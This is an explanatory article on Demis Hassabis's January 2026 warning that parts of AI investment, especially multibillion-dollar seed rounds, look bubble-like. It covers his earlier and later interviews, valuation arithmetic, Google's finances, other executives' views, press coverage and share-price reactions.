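# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 warning that parts of AI investment look bubble-like

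## The interview in Davos and the terms it uses

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that parts of the investment in artificial intelligence looked "bubble-like". In a bubble, prices or investment stay well above what the assets' expected earnings can justify because the owners hope to sell on or raise more money. Hassabis gave the example of very large seed rounds. A seed round is a new company's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors, and some AI start-ups were raising billions of dollars in theirs before they had a product. He thought corrections might follow, in which prices or funding would fall towards what earnings can support. He said Google would be fine if the bubble burst.

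Hassabis was speaking in Davos, the Swiss town where the World Economic Forum held its annual meeting of politicians, executives and investors from 19 to 23 January. In *AI Davos*, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) described a week-long argument there over whether AI was in a bubble or a strong investment cycle, with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, arguing for the cycle. Hassabis gave several interviews that week, not all of them focused on money. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported his view that scarce memory chips and a retreat from open research were limiting how fast AI could advance. New Atlas reported that Hassabis had earlier made much the same point about a bubble on the podcast Hard Fork.

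Melissa Heikkilä, Stephen Morris and Roula Khalaf wrote the Financial Times article, which came out on or just before Saturday 24 January 2026. The newspaper's 20-minute video is dated 24 January. A Dutch outlet was already citing the interview that day, according to Ground News' *Google's Ai Chief Sees Investments that Resemble a Bubble* (2026), and the following Monday Gavin Haynes wrote in UnHerd (2026) that it was published "over the weekend". The South African business site BizNews republished the full text under the Financial Times' copyright line, so readers can check the wording without a subscription.

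### What Hassabis said and what the reporters wrote

Other outlets reported Hassabis's wording imprecisely within days, so it needs checking. Four passages of his own speech in the article matter here: the word "bubble-like", a sentence about multibillion-dollar seed rounds, the phrase "corrections in some parts of the market", and "If the bubble bursts we will be fine". The reporters, not Hassabis, described some investment as "detached from commercial realities", but one of the summaries that Ground News collected presented this as his belief, along with the claim that the bubble was growing. Ground News' own headline, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Warns AI Investment Looks ‘Bubble-Like’*, omitted the qualification that he meant only parts of the market, though the summary beneath included it. Haynes quoted Hassabis in UnHerd as saying that Google "has deep enough pockets to ride this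 one out", but that sentence does not appear in the printed article. It may come from the video or be a loose rendering of "we will be fine", so it is safer not to use it as evidence.

Hassabis's claims vary widely in precision. His claim that parts of AI investment are bubble-like commits him to little until someone specifies which parts. His most concrete claim is that multibillion-dollar seed rounds for companies without a product are unsustainable, since such rounds have dates, sizes and known investors. However, investors could stop funding new rounds of this kind without the companies that already hold the money failing. His claim that corrections may follow in some parts of the market is so weak that a single bad quarter for start-up funding might be enough to confirm it.

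Hassabis's claim that Google would be "fine" could mean that the company would survive, that it could keep spending on AI at the same rate, or that its shareholders would lose nothing. The phrase "the bubble" also doesn't quite fit his insistence that only parts of the market are affected, though he may have been using the interviewers' word.

He named no company in the printed text, though his description fits Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that raised about $2bn in its first round in 2025. He did not say when a correction might come or how large it might be. In the same week he told Kantrowitz that parts of the industry "probably are" in a bubble and that for other parts "it remains to be seen", but he did not call AI as a whole a bubble.

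### Hassabis and Google in January 2026

Hassabis, a scientist as well as an executive, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Demis Hassabis*. The laboratory became famous for AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. AlphaFold brought him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and more than 3 million researchers now use it, Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its listed parent company, Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over running the laboratory.

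Alphabet, which funds the laboratory Hassabis runs, reached a market value of $4tn on 12 January 2026, a week before the forum opened, making it the second most valuable company in the world after Nvidia, according to Axios' *Alphabet is Wall Street's AI darling* (2026). It had overtaken Apple a few days earlier for the first time since 2019. Reuters' *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026) linked the improved sentiment to Google's AI strategy and to its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. Cloud revenue had risen 34%, and Google had a backlog of $155bn in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. Google had also released Gemini 3, a new generation of its main AI model, in November 2025.

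A company can have a sound business and an overpriced stock at the same time, which affects how to read the reassurance. Enthusiasm for AI had helped to lift Alphabet's own shares, so they would have further to fall if that enthusiasm disappeared.

Hassabis also had personal interests at stake. Well-funded start-ups compete with his laboratory for researchers, and some of their founders used to work for him, which gives him a reason to think their funding excessive. But the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* cited people familiar with the matter who said that he had been an angel investor in Anthropic, one of Google's main AI rivals, meaning that he put his own money into the company when it was very young. A general collapse in the value of AI start-ups would presumably cost him money if he still holds the stake.

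### How a seed round sets a price

Most start-ups cannot borrow much, because they have no profits to cover interest and little property to pledge. They sell shares instead, often to venture capital firms. These firms raise money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families for funds that typically run for about ten years, and use it to buy minority stakes in young companies. The stakes seldom pay dividends and are hard to sell, so a fund usually gets its money back only when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. Many of the investments return little or nothing, so a handful have to earn enough to cover the losses on the others.

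A fund can sensibly back a company that will probably fail if the rare success would be large enough. The lack of a product is not by itself a sign of a bubble, because seed money is meant to pay for building one. Hassabis objected to companies being priced in the billions without a product.

A small example shows how the price comes about. Suppose the founders of a company own all of its 8 million shares, and an investor offers $2m on the footing that the company is worth $8m before the new money arrives. That $8m is the pre-money valuation. It makes each share worth $1, so the company issues 2 million new shares to the investor. The company now has $2m in the bank that it did not have before, and its post-money valuation is $10m. The investor holds 2 million of 10 million shares, or 20%. The rule behind the figure is:

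investor's stake = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

The founders still have their 8 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 100% of the company to 80%, which is called dilution. This doesn't harm them as long as the smaller stake is worth at least as much as the larger one was. At the agreed price, both are worth $8m.

In the example, one investor has paid $2m for a fifth of the company, and the $10m valuation comes from applying the same price per share to all the shares. The investor has probably bought preferred shares, which commonly carry a right to be repaid before the founders if someone buys the company. If the company sells for only $3m, an investor with that right takes the first $2m, whereas an ordinary 20% stake would bring $600,000. Such protection makes it easier for an investor to agree to a high valuation, so the headline figure overstates what the founders'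 ordinary shares are worth.

The company spends the $2m on salaries and computers. It has no revenue, so it has to raise more, perhaps within two years. If things have gone well, new investors might put in $10m at a pre-money valuation of $40m. Each share is then worth $4, and the company issues 2.5 million new ones. The seed investor's stake falls from 20% to 16%, but its value on paper rises from $2m to $8m.

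If things have gone badly, the best offer may be $2m at a pre-money valuation of $5m. This is a down round, meaning the valuation is lower than in the previous round. Shares now sell for 50 cents, so the company must issue 4 million of them, and the founders' stake drops to 57%. The seed investor has lost half of its $2m on paper. Employees paid partly in shares have also lost half the value of those shares, and the best may leave. If no offer comes, the company closes or sells itself for what it can get.

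The same arithmetic applies to a seed round of any size. In February 2026, less than four weeks after the interview appeared, PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab* relayed a report that David Silver, who had worked under Hassabis, was raising a $1bn seed round at a valuation of $4bn before the new money. On those terms the post-money valuation is $5bn and the new investors get 20%, the same share that $2m bought in the example, at 500 times the size. If they want ten times their money and two later rounds each dilute them by a fifth, their 20% becomes 12.8%, and the company must be worth about $78bn for that stake to be worth $10bn. With the same target and dilution, a seed investor in the small company needs it to reach about $156m, which many more companies do.

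Investors also have less to check the price against than they would in a later round. When Databricks, which sells data and AI software, raised money at a valuation of $52bn before the new cash, the Financial Times' *Big bets on AI point to venture capital industry's shift* divided that valuation by the company's revenue and got a multiple of about 17, for a business growing at 60% a year. Investors can't do this for a start-up without a product, because it has no revenue. They base the price on the founders' reputations and the size of the market the company might one day enter, and they rely on somebody paying more in the next round.

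The same column recalled that private rounds of $1bn or more were once rare at any stage of a company's life. By the end of January 2026, the headline of *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (Garfinkle, 2026) put the share of seed and Series A rounds (Series A normally follows seed) that passed $100m at 40%. That figure is hard to believe if it counts rounds, since ordinary seed rounds raise only a few million dollars. It would be plausible as a share of the money raised, and would mean that a few very large deals made up much of the total.

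### How Google pays instead

Google pays for most of its AI work from its existing businesses' earnings, so it does not depend on another funding round. Two accounting terms help in judging how much it can spend this way. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, servers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash that the business brings in minus capital expenditure. A company that takes in $100bn in cash from its operations and spends $70bn on data centres has a free cash flow of $30bn, which it can save, pay out to shareholders or use to reduce debt. If it raises its spending to $120bn and still takes in $100bn, it has to draw $20bn from savings or borrow it.

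Google was funding its AI expansion with a lower percentage of debt than any other hyperscaler (a company that runs the largest cloud data centres), according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was projecting a $14bn loss for 2026 and testing advertisements. Asked in Davos whether he felt pressure to earn money in such ways, Hassabis told Axios that his side felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions".

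Profit alone is a poor guide to how long a company can sustain this spending. Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used, but the company pays most of the cash at the start. During a building boom, a company can therefore report rising profits and shrinking free cash flow in the same quarter. Financial strain at Google would probably appear in its free cash flow first.

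## Hassabis's other remarks on an AI bubble

Hassabis was criticising how people talked about AI almost two years before the Davos interview. In spring 2024 he told the Financial Times that AI had attracted hype and "maybe some grifting", as cryptocurrencies had, and that this "clouds the science and the research". Quartz reported that he also thought AI was in a way "not hyped enough", while people were talking about things that were "just not real". Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, found the comparison with crypto reasonable from a funding perspective: crypto start-ups had raised close to $50bn across 2021 and 2022, then less than $10bn in 2023. But Sloan added the funding figures, and Hassabis's own worry was about research, so his 2024 remarks were not an early warning about valuations.

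### From Hard Fork to CNBC

In November 2025, the week Google released Gemini 3, Kevin Roose, a host of the technology podcast Hard Fork, asked Hassabis whether AI was in a bubble. Hassabis called this "too binary a question" and stressed that he was giving only his own opinion. He said some parts of the industry were "probably in a bubble", giving the example of "multi-ten-billion-dollar" seed rounds for companies that had talented teams but "basically nothing" else. He then said more cautiously that such rounds "might be the first signs of some kind of bubble". New Atlas' *'AI industry is in a bubble' warns Google DeepMind co-founder* (2025) left both "parts" and "probably" out of its headline and put the resulting claim in quotation marks.

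Hassabis gave his fullest account on Google DeepMind's own podcast, in an episode dated 16 December 2025. The host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked what would happen if there was a bubble and it burst. In the automatic transcript, StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), he again rejects the yes-or-no question and again gives seed rounds as his example. This time he described start-ups that "basically haven't even got going yet" raising money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars, which he guessed was "probably not" sustainable, "at least not in general". The quotations in ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of* match the transcript apart from minor differences, so the wording is fairly reliable.

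Hassabis and Fry recorded the episode somewhat earlier than its date suggests. Hassabis mentions that Nano Banana Pro, an image generator Google released on 20 November, had come out the week before, so they must have spoken in late November, within about a fortnight of the Hard Fork interview.

On 15 January 2026 CNBC released the first episode of its podcast The Tech Download, in which Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach interviewed Hassabis in London. According to GMX's *DeepMind CEO admits AI ‘might be in a bubble’*, he expected "overexuberance" once everyone realised how transformative a technology was, followed by "a reckoning", and said "the things that are real will survive and flourish". He called part of this "almost inevitable". GMX took him to mean a decline in the industry, though the quoted words could also refer to the overexuberance or the whole cycle. Either way, he was now forecasting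 a fall, whereas in November and December he had only considered what Google would do if one came.

### How the sums changed

Hassabis used seed rounds as his example each time, but he sometimes cited the amount raised and sometimes the valuation. If investors take 20% of the company, as in the earlier seed round example, the valuation after the round is five times the amount raised. The table uses that share to convert his figures so they can be compared. In the table, "tens of billions" means at least $20bn and "multibillion" means at least $2bn.

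| Interview | What he described | Money raised | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Fork, November 2025 | Rounds of tens of billions | $20bn or more | $100bn or more |
| Google DeepMind podcast, December 2025 | Valuations of tens of billions | $4bn or more | $20bn or more |
| CNBC, 15 January 2026 | Multibillion-dollar valuations, in GMX's paraphrase | $400m or more | $2bn or more |
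| Financial Times, January 2026 | Multibillion-dollar rounds | $2bn or more | $10bn or more |

The smallest funding round that would fit Hassabis's description in the Financial Times interview is a tenth the size of the smallest that would fit his November description. The CNBC figure is even lower, but it comes from a reporter's paraphrase, so it deserves less weight than the others.

The biggest drop in his figures came between two conversations held within about two weeks of each other, which makes it less likely that he was retreating from an exaggeration. He was speaking off the cuff and may have said "rounds" on Hard Fork when he meant "valuations". The difference still matters for testing his claim, because Thinking Machines Lab's first round of about $2bn fits what he told the Financial Times but is only a tenth of the smallest round that would fit his words on Hard Fork.

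### What stayed the same, and what the Davos interview added

Hassabis never called AI as a whole a bubble in these interviews, and he was consistently more worried about start-ups than about large technology companies. Speaking to Fry about the large companies' valuations, he said there was "a lot of real business underlying that", then added "but remains to be seen". ITPro reported the reassurance without the qualification. These remarks suggest that he thought the start-up funding rounds were probably unsustainable and had not made up his mind about big technology stocks, which include Alphabet's.

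Hassabis was much more confident about Google. On Hard Fork he said the company's job was "to be winning in both cases", and that in a retrenchment it would be "best-placed to take advantage". He told Fry that he did not worry too much about whether there was a bubble, because Google had its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and profitable products to put its models into. He told CNBC that he wanted to be in a position "to win either way", according to the interview site Stellar Moments in *Demis Hassabis: Google's AI Engine Room and the Race to AGI* (2026). Pichai was more guarded, telling the BBC in November that no company, including Google, would be immune.

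In the Financial Times interview, Hassabis added the word "corrections", limited to some parts of the market. CNBC's "reckoning" had anticipated the idea by about a week, but a reckoning could also mean that weak products fail while investors lose little. He also said "If the bubble bursts we will be fine", which is blunter about the danger than "retrenchment", the word he had preferred earlier. But he was promising less for Google, since being fine means only getting through a crash, not winning from it. He had repeatedly presented a downturn as an opportunity, which readers who know only the Davos interview could miss.

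### Why he expects overreaction

Hassabis thinks people believe too little in new technologies as important as AI at first, and too much later. In the conversation with Fry, he called the present enthusiasm "an overreaction to the underreaction". He said that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, people doubted that AI was possible or wondered what it was for, but now it seemed to be the only thing anyone in business talked about. In a talk at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) introduced and published, he remembered that British venture capitalists were "quite confused" by DeepMind's plan. The company was then running on a couple of million dollars, which he joked would not cover an intern today.

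Hassabis told Fry that the internet and mobile technology had gone through the same swing. On CNBC he compared AI with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors put large sums into internet companies, many of which failed after 2000. He said the internet still turned out to be critical, and that the period produced some "generational companies."

Hassabis told Fry that a profound technology would bring an "over correction", by which he meant the boom itself, with people who had underrated AI now overrating it. Some reports reversed this and treated the over-correction as a coming fall. The full headline of *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says some AI startups are wildly overpriced*, a news story reposted by 1001rss, included the words "a correction is coming", and the text described the over-correction as "imminent". Hassabis did not predict a fall in that passage, though a boom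 that has overshot may well end in one.

This is a plausible account of how opinion shifts, but it is weak evidence about current prices because it doesn't show how far the overreaction has gone. People who ignored a technology for years might still be paying too little for it after its price has risen sharply. His examples are also technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often enthusiasm ends with little surviving. Mobile is the weaker parallel, since the smartphone boom that began in 2007 did not end in a crash like the one of 2000. Under his explanation, investors could overpay because they sincerely expect too much, even if none of them hoped to resell at a higher price.

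Hassabis also thinks AI is overhyped in the short term and underrated in the long term, a view he held well before the bubble interviews. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* reported it from another podcast, and Fry reminded him that he had said it in their previous conversation. Around April 2026 he repeated it to the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings, in a conversation that Versolexis transcribed. He said AI was "a bit overhyped" for the coming year, but that people still did not appreciate how revolutionary it would be over about ten years.

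Investors can be too optimistic about the timing of AI and also underrate the technology, but that doesn't settle whether a start-up is too expensive. Suppose investors want a return of 15% a year and expect a company to be worth $10bn in three years. Ignoring later dilution, they can pay up to $6.6bn for it today, which is $10bn divided by 1.15 three times. If the company takes twelve years to reach $10bn, it is worth only $1.9bn today, and investors who paid $6.6bn were far too optimistic about the timing. But if they also underrated the technology, and the company is worth $40bn after those twelve years, today's value is $7.5bn and they got a reasonable deal. The company would still have to find enough money to last the twelve years. Hassabis therefore needs another reason to think that the seed rounds are overpriced, and the one he gives is that these companies have barely started.

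He is more patient with Alphabet's own young businesses. On Hard Fork he listed robotics, gaming, drug discovery and the driverless-car company Waymo among new areas that would "take a while to mature". He thought half a dozen to a dozen of them could become businesses worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's existing profits can support them in the meantime, an advantage independent start-ups lack. Still, a seed investor would need much the same optimism about distant returns.

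### After the Davos interviews

Hassabis seems to have said little about a bubble between February and December 2026, and some of what appeared in February came from Davos. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis Thinks Ads in Chatbots Are a Bad Idea* (2026), dated 4 February, summarised a Davos interview in which he again expected Google to win however the AI market turned out. A bubble does not come up in Fortune's interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), published a week later. The headline of the accompanying article, Lichtenberg's *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (2026), referred to a "10- or 15-year shakeout" first. "Shakeout" was the magazine's word, and Hassabis had used that span of years for the arrival of a "new golden era of discovery". He also mentioned Wall Street and Alphabet's share price, which had risen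 by about 65% in 2025, as signs that outsiders were starting to notice Google's momentum. He evidently did not regard that rise as a symptom of the excess he saw elsewhere.

His remarks to Stebbings in the spring help clarify which large investments he approves of. Asked how to spread the wealth from AI, he suggested that pension funds might buy into "all the big AI companies". Asked about European technology, he complained that its companies could not raise the billion-dollar rounds they needed to challenge the established giants. He was talking about growth-stage companies, which already have something to expand, so this is consistent with his doubts about seed rounds. His remarks also suggest that he did not think the whole sector was about to collapse.

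Hassabis was raising a large sum himself at about this time. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs alongside his work at Google, completed a $2.1bn funding round led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). Isomorphic had not yet tested a drug in people, but it was nearly five years old and this was a Series B round, which normally comes two stages after seed. By January it also had 17 drug programmes and partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. Hassabis can consistently defend this round and criticise the seed rounds if his objection is that the start-ups have done too little to justify their price, and not just that a company with nothing to sell is raising billions.

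At Stanford he came close to repeating his old complaint about grifting. He said some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements about AI, and that "raising money" might be among the motives behind some of that messaging. He named nobody and said nothing about valuations. By October he was speaking publicly as chair of Google DeepMind, mostly about regulation. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported his call for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. 澎湃新闻's account of his Wall Street Journal interview that month covers regulation, science and the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not a bubble. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

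This silence is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because Roose and Fry had asked him about a bubble directly, while Stebbings and the interviewers at Fortune and Stanford did not. He did come to expect AGI sooner. In April he thought there was a very good chance of it within five years, and by October he expected it in two to three. That makes it harder to dismiss the seed rounds as too early, since a ten-year venture capital fund would still hold its stakes when AGI arrived. He could answer that established laboratories will get most of the benefits. He told Stebbings that the three or four leading ones, including Google's, were starting to pull away from the rest.

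## Other executives, the press and the markets

Several other executives talked about an AI bubble in the months around the Davos interview. Most, like Hassabis, thought the technology would succeed. They disagreed about whether investors were paying too much and, if so, for what.

### Where other executives saw the excess

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. His example, similar to the one Hassabis would later use, was start-ups with a few people and an idea raising money at very high valuations. Altman still sought more money for OpenAI. He missed Davos, Kantrowitz noted, and had recently been in the Middle East seeking investment for a financing round of a reported $50bn.

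Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chair of Amazon, said in Turin in October 2025 that AI was in an industrial bubble. He meant that investors were funding good and bad ideas alike and that many would lose money, but that society would keep the inventions. He too found it odd that investors would give billions of dollars to a team of about six people.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said at a New York Times conference in December 2025 that he was confident in the technology but less sure about the economics. Data centres take a year or two to build, so an AI company has to commit to paying for them before it knows what its revenue will be. If it commits to too little computing power, it can't serve its customers, and if it commits to too much, it may go bankrupt. Amodei thought some competitors, whom he did not name, were taking too much risk.

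At Davos on 20 January, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered a test for whether AI was a bubble. Speaking with Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock and interim co-chair of the forum, he said a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology firms, because the boom would then be "purely supply side". The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) also reported that he was confident AI would pass the test, for instance by helping to develop new drugs.

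The early results were poor. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) cited a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies reported getting nothing out of AI, and only 10% to 12% reported benefits to revenue or costs. Nadella's test also measures how widely AI's benefits spread, rather than whether investors are overpaying. If only technology firms gain from AI, their customers will presumably stop paying for it eventually, and the expected earnings won't arrive. But a technology can spread through the whole economy and still leave investors with losses. People who bought internet shares in 1999, for example, often lost most of their money.

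Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected the idea of a bubble the next day, also in conversation with Fink. He called the spending the largest infrastructure build-out in human history (Lichtenberg and Nolan, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI bubble fears are dwarfed*). He said the sums were large because every AI product needs energy, chips and data centres, and that the world had spent only a few hundred billion dollars of the trillions required. His argument explains why the spending is so high, but it assumes that buyers of AI will eventually pay enough to cover it, which is the point in dispute.

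Huang's better argument was that the spot price for renting Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, was rising, even for chips two generations old. The spot price is the going rate without a long contract. If old chips still rent at good prices, data centres can earn money for longer than sceptics assume, and the demand for computing is real in the sense that customers are paying for it now.

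But some of those customers pay with investors' money. Huang said that 2025 had been the biggest year in the history of venture capital and that most of the money had gone to AI companies. These companies need a lot of chips, so the funding that Hassabis doubted helps hold up the rental price that Huang cited against a bubble. A rising rental price therefore can't rule out that start-ups are overpriced, though a falling one would be a useful warning. Kantrowitz found Huang's account consistent with what he had heard from the leaders of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. But they are hardly independent of Nvidia, which announced a $2bn investment in CoreWeave the following Monday.

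Fink agreed with Huang and asked on stage whether the world was investing enough. ThinkAdvisor (2026) quoted him telling Bloomberg TV that he sincerely believed there was "no bubble in the AI space", though there would be "some big failures". Fortune (2026) reported in March that he considered "one or two" bankruptcies among AI companies inevitable and was "good with that", but still wanted more investment in AI infrastructure.

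Fink and Hassabis therefore disagree less than it seems. Both expected some companies to fail, but Fink didn't think that failures make a bubble. He has a point, since a venture capital fund spreads its money and can do well even if most of its companies fail. Fink says in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* that BlackRock manages about $14tn of other people's money. The firm can likewise spread that money across an industry, but an investor whose only shares are in a company that fails is worse off.

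Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, a start-up that sells AI agents for customer service, told CNBC that week, "It probably is a bubble." He expected a correction and consolidation over the next few years, and thought this came with innovation, which needs "messy competition". He had already told The Verge that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money", according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI’s double bubble trouble*.

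### Whether executives only see bubbles elsewhere

One objection to these statements is that executives tend to see a bubble in other companies' businesses but not in their own. The table lists each speaker's view next to what his company sells.

| Speaker | Where he saw excess | What his company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, August 2025 | Investors in general, and tiny start-ups with high valuations | AI models and ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
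| Jeff Bezos, October 2025 | Bad ideas that investors fund along with good ones | Cloud computing and retail (Amazon) |
| Dario Amodei, December 2025 | Some competitors' commitments to buy computing power | AI models (Anthropic) |
| Satya Nadella, 20 January 2026 | Nowhere yet, but a risk if only technology firms benefit | Cloud computing and office software with AI (Microsoft) |
| Jensen Huang, 21 January 2026 | Nowhere | AI chips (Nvidia) |
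| Larry Fink, 22 January 2026 | Nowhere, though he expected big failures | Investment funds, including infrastructure funds (BlackRock) |
| Bret Taylor, January 2026 | AI as a whole, probably | AI customer-service agents (Sierra) |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | Multibillion-dollar seed rounds and some other parts of the market | Search, advertising, cloud computing and AI models (Google) |

The executives' views mostly matched their business interests. Huang sells chips to companies building AI and saw no bubble. Fink raises money for infrastructure and didn't see one either. BlackRock had joined Microsoft and Nvidia in a partnership to finance data centres, so Fink's two guests on stage were also his business partners. Nadella's remedy for a possible bubble was for more companies to adopt AI, which would bring Microsoft more customers. Amodei, whose company was competing with bigger spenders,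 thought some others were spending too much. Hassabis, whose company funds its AI from profits, was most worried about companies that depend on outside funding.

None of them was necessarily wrong. The position that gives people a motive to say something often gives them good reasons for it too. As a rival of the new laboratories, Hassabis probably knows better than most investors what a team of twenty good researchers can do in two years.

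A motive makes a statement weaker evidence because the speaker is more likely to make it even if it is false. To use invented numbers, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that the large seed rounds are overpriced. A disinterested expert might say they are overpriced 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The expert is four times as likely to say so if it is true, so the reader should move from 50% to 80%. A rival of the start-ups might say so 90% of the time if it is true, but also 60% of the time if it is false. The rival is only one and a half times as likely to say so if it is true, so the reader should move from 50% to 60%.

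By this reasoning, an outsider learns very little from Hassabis's remark that Google would be fine, since nearly any Google executive would say so in nearly any circumstances. An outsider learns more from Pichai's warning in BBC News' *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'* because he included his own company. Hassabis's criticism of seed rounds is somewhere in between, because his early investment in Anthropic and his role at Isomorphic Labs gave him reasons not to want a general slowdown in funding.

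Taylor's warning is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Sierra and OpenAI both depend on investors, and he told them that they were probably in a bubble. He may have expected his own companies to survive, in which case the failure of competitors would help him. But that kind of explanation would fit almost any statement. If an executive who denies a bubble is protecting his share price, and one who admits it is hoping his rivals will fail, then self-interest doesn't help predict what executives will say.

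Altman, Bezos and Hassabis, who run or own competing businesses, all cited small teams with huge funding as examples of bubble-like investment. Their agreement is less persuasive because all three represent large AI companies that lose staff to such start-ups, which gives them a shared reason to criticise these start-ups.

People further from that rivalry also saw a bubble, but not specifically in seed rounds. Stephen Wolfram, a scientist whose company sells mathematical software, answered "obviously yes" when asked at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences whether AI was in a bubble. In October 2026 Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said investors were "almost certainly" in one, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). Griffin doesn't sell AI, though a hedge fund can profit from falling prices as well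 as rising ones. He also said American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from their AI models. This is close to the test Nadella had proposed nine months earlier, but Griffin was much less confident about the result.

### How the press reported the interview

Hassabis had qualified nearly everything he said about a bubble, and the qualifications were the first thing other outlets dropped when they repeated his remarks. The trading app Moomoo carried a post headlined *DeepMind CEO Warns AI Boom May Be Coming to an End*, which it attributed to the Financial Times, though Hassabis had not said this. The text of the post was much more careful and fairly accurate, mentioning signs of excess in "parts" of the industry and a possible pullback in "some segments". It did change his claim that Google would be fine into the claim, which he had made in earlier interviews, that Google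 would have an advantage.

A reader corrected the headline in the comments, pointing out that Hassabis was warning about overheated start-ups, not predicting the end of the boom. But the reader mistakenly put the start-ups' valuations at hundreds of billions of dollars, when Hassabis had said tens of billions in December. The comment seems to be a machine translation from Japanese, which has a separate word for a hundred million, and translators easily make tenfold errors when converting such numbers.

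*The Voice of Reason at Davos* (2026), an article on an AI news site, exaggerated in a different way. It called his remarks a "stark warning" and said the funding boom "may soon face a harsh correction". Hassabis had mentioned corrections in some parts of the market, but he hadn't said they would come soon or be harsh. Adding those two words turned a vague remark into a forecast that events could quickly prove wrong.

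Other outlets reported the warning more accurately. The Dutch summary that Ground News listed on the Saturday limited it to certain parts of the sector and said that Hassabis expected his own employer to be largely unaffected. ITPro had put the word "startups" in its headline on his December remarks. A week before the Financial Times article, GMX ran a headline saying he admitted that AI "might be in a bubble", but restored "parts of the AI industry" in the opening sentence. These few examples can't show how most of the coverage went, but they suggest that the errors were mostly in headlines, where a word like "parts" takes up space and makes the story less exciting.

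The press treated Nadella similarly. He described what would count as a bubble and said he was confident that AI would avoid it, but Fortune's headline called this his "biggest AI bubble warning yet". A day later Lichtenberg and Nolan listed him with Bezos and David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, among those warning of "potential for pain". A count based on headlines alone would have overstated how many executives believed in a bubble.

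In an UnHerd column on 26 January, Gavin Haynes (2026) was less concerned with whether there was a bubble than with who would be left after it. He dismissed most of what Hassabis had said as "practiced blandishments", but took the line about Google having "deep enough pockets" as a hint about the industry's future. He suggested that if OpenAI and Anthropic ran out of money, Google could be the only company left, or could share the market with Microsoft. OpenAI would then be remembered like AltaVista, a search engine that Google displaced.

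The quotation is weak evidence for Haynes's argument because it does not appear in the printed interview. He could have relied instead on Hassabis's comments on Hard Fork about winning in a retrenchment, which better support Haynes's reading.

Some of his facts are less reliable than his argument. He put OpenAI's losses at $5bn a year, but the company was projecting a $14bn loss for 2026. The higher figure partly helps his case, because OpenAI would run out of money sooner, but running a similar loss for years would also cost Google more. He also wrote that Microsoft got its stake in OpenAI during the attempt to remove Altman in late 2023, although Microsoft had first invested in 2019.

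### Share prices on the following Monday

American stock markets were closed when the interview came out, and prices rose on Monday 26 January, the first day investors could react. The table uses closing prices for Alphabet's two listed share classes from Fund Library's *Alphabet Inc* and Stock Alarm's *Alphabet Inc*. Monday's index figures come from Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/26/2026* (2026), and subtracting the day's gains gives Friday's closes.

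| | Friday 23 January | Monday 26 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, class A (with votes) | $327.93 | $333.26 | +1.63% |
| Alphabet, class C (without votes) | $328.43 | $333.59 | +1.57% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 23,501.25 | 23,601.36 | +0.43% |
| S&P 500 | 6,915.61 | 6,950.23 | +0.50% |

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They work out what the share would probably have done that day without the news and subtract this from what it actually did. The difference is called the abnormal return:

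abnormal return = actual return − expected return

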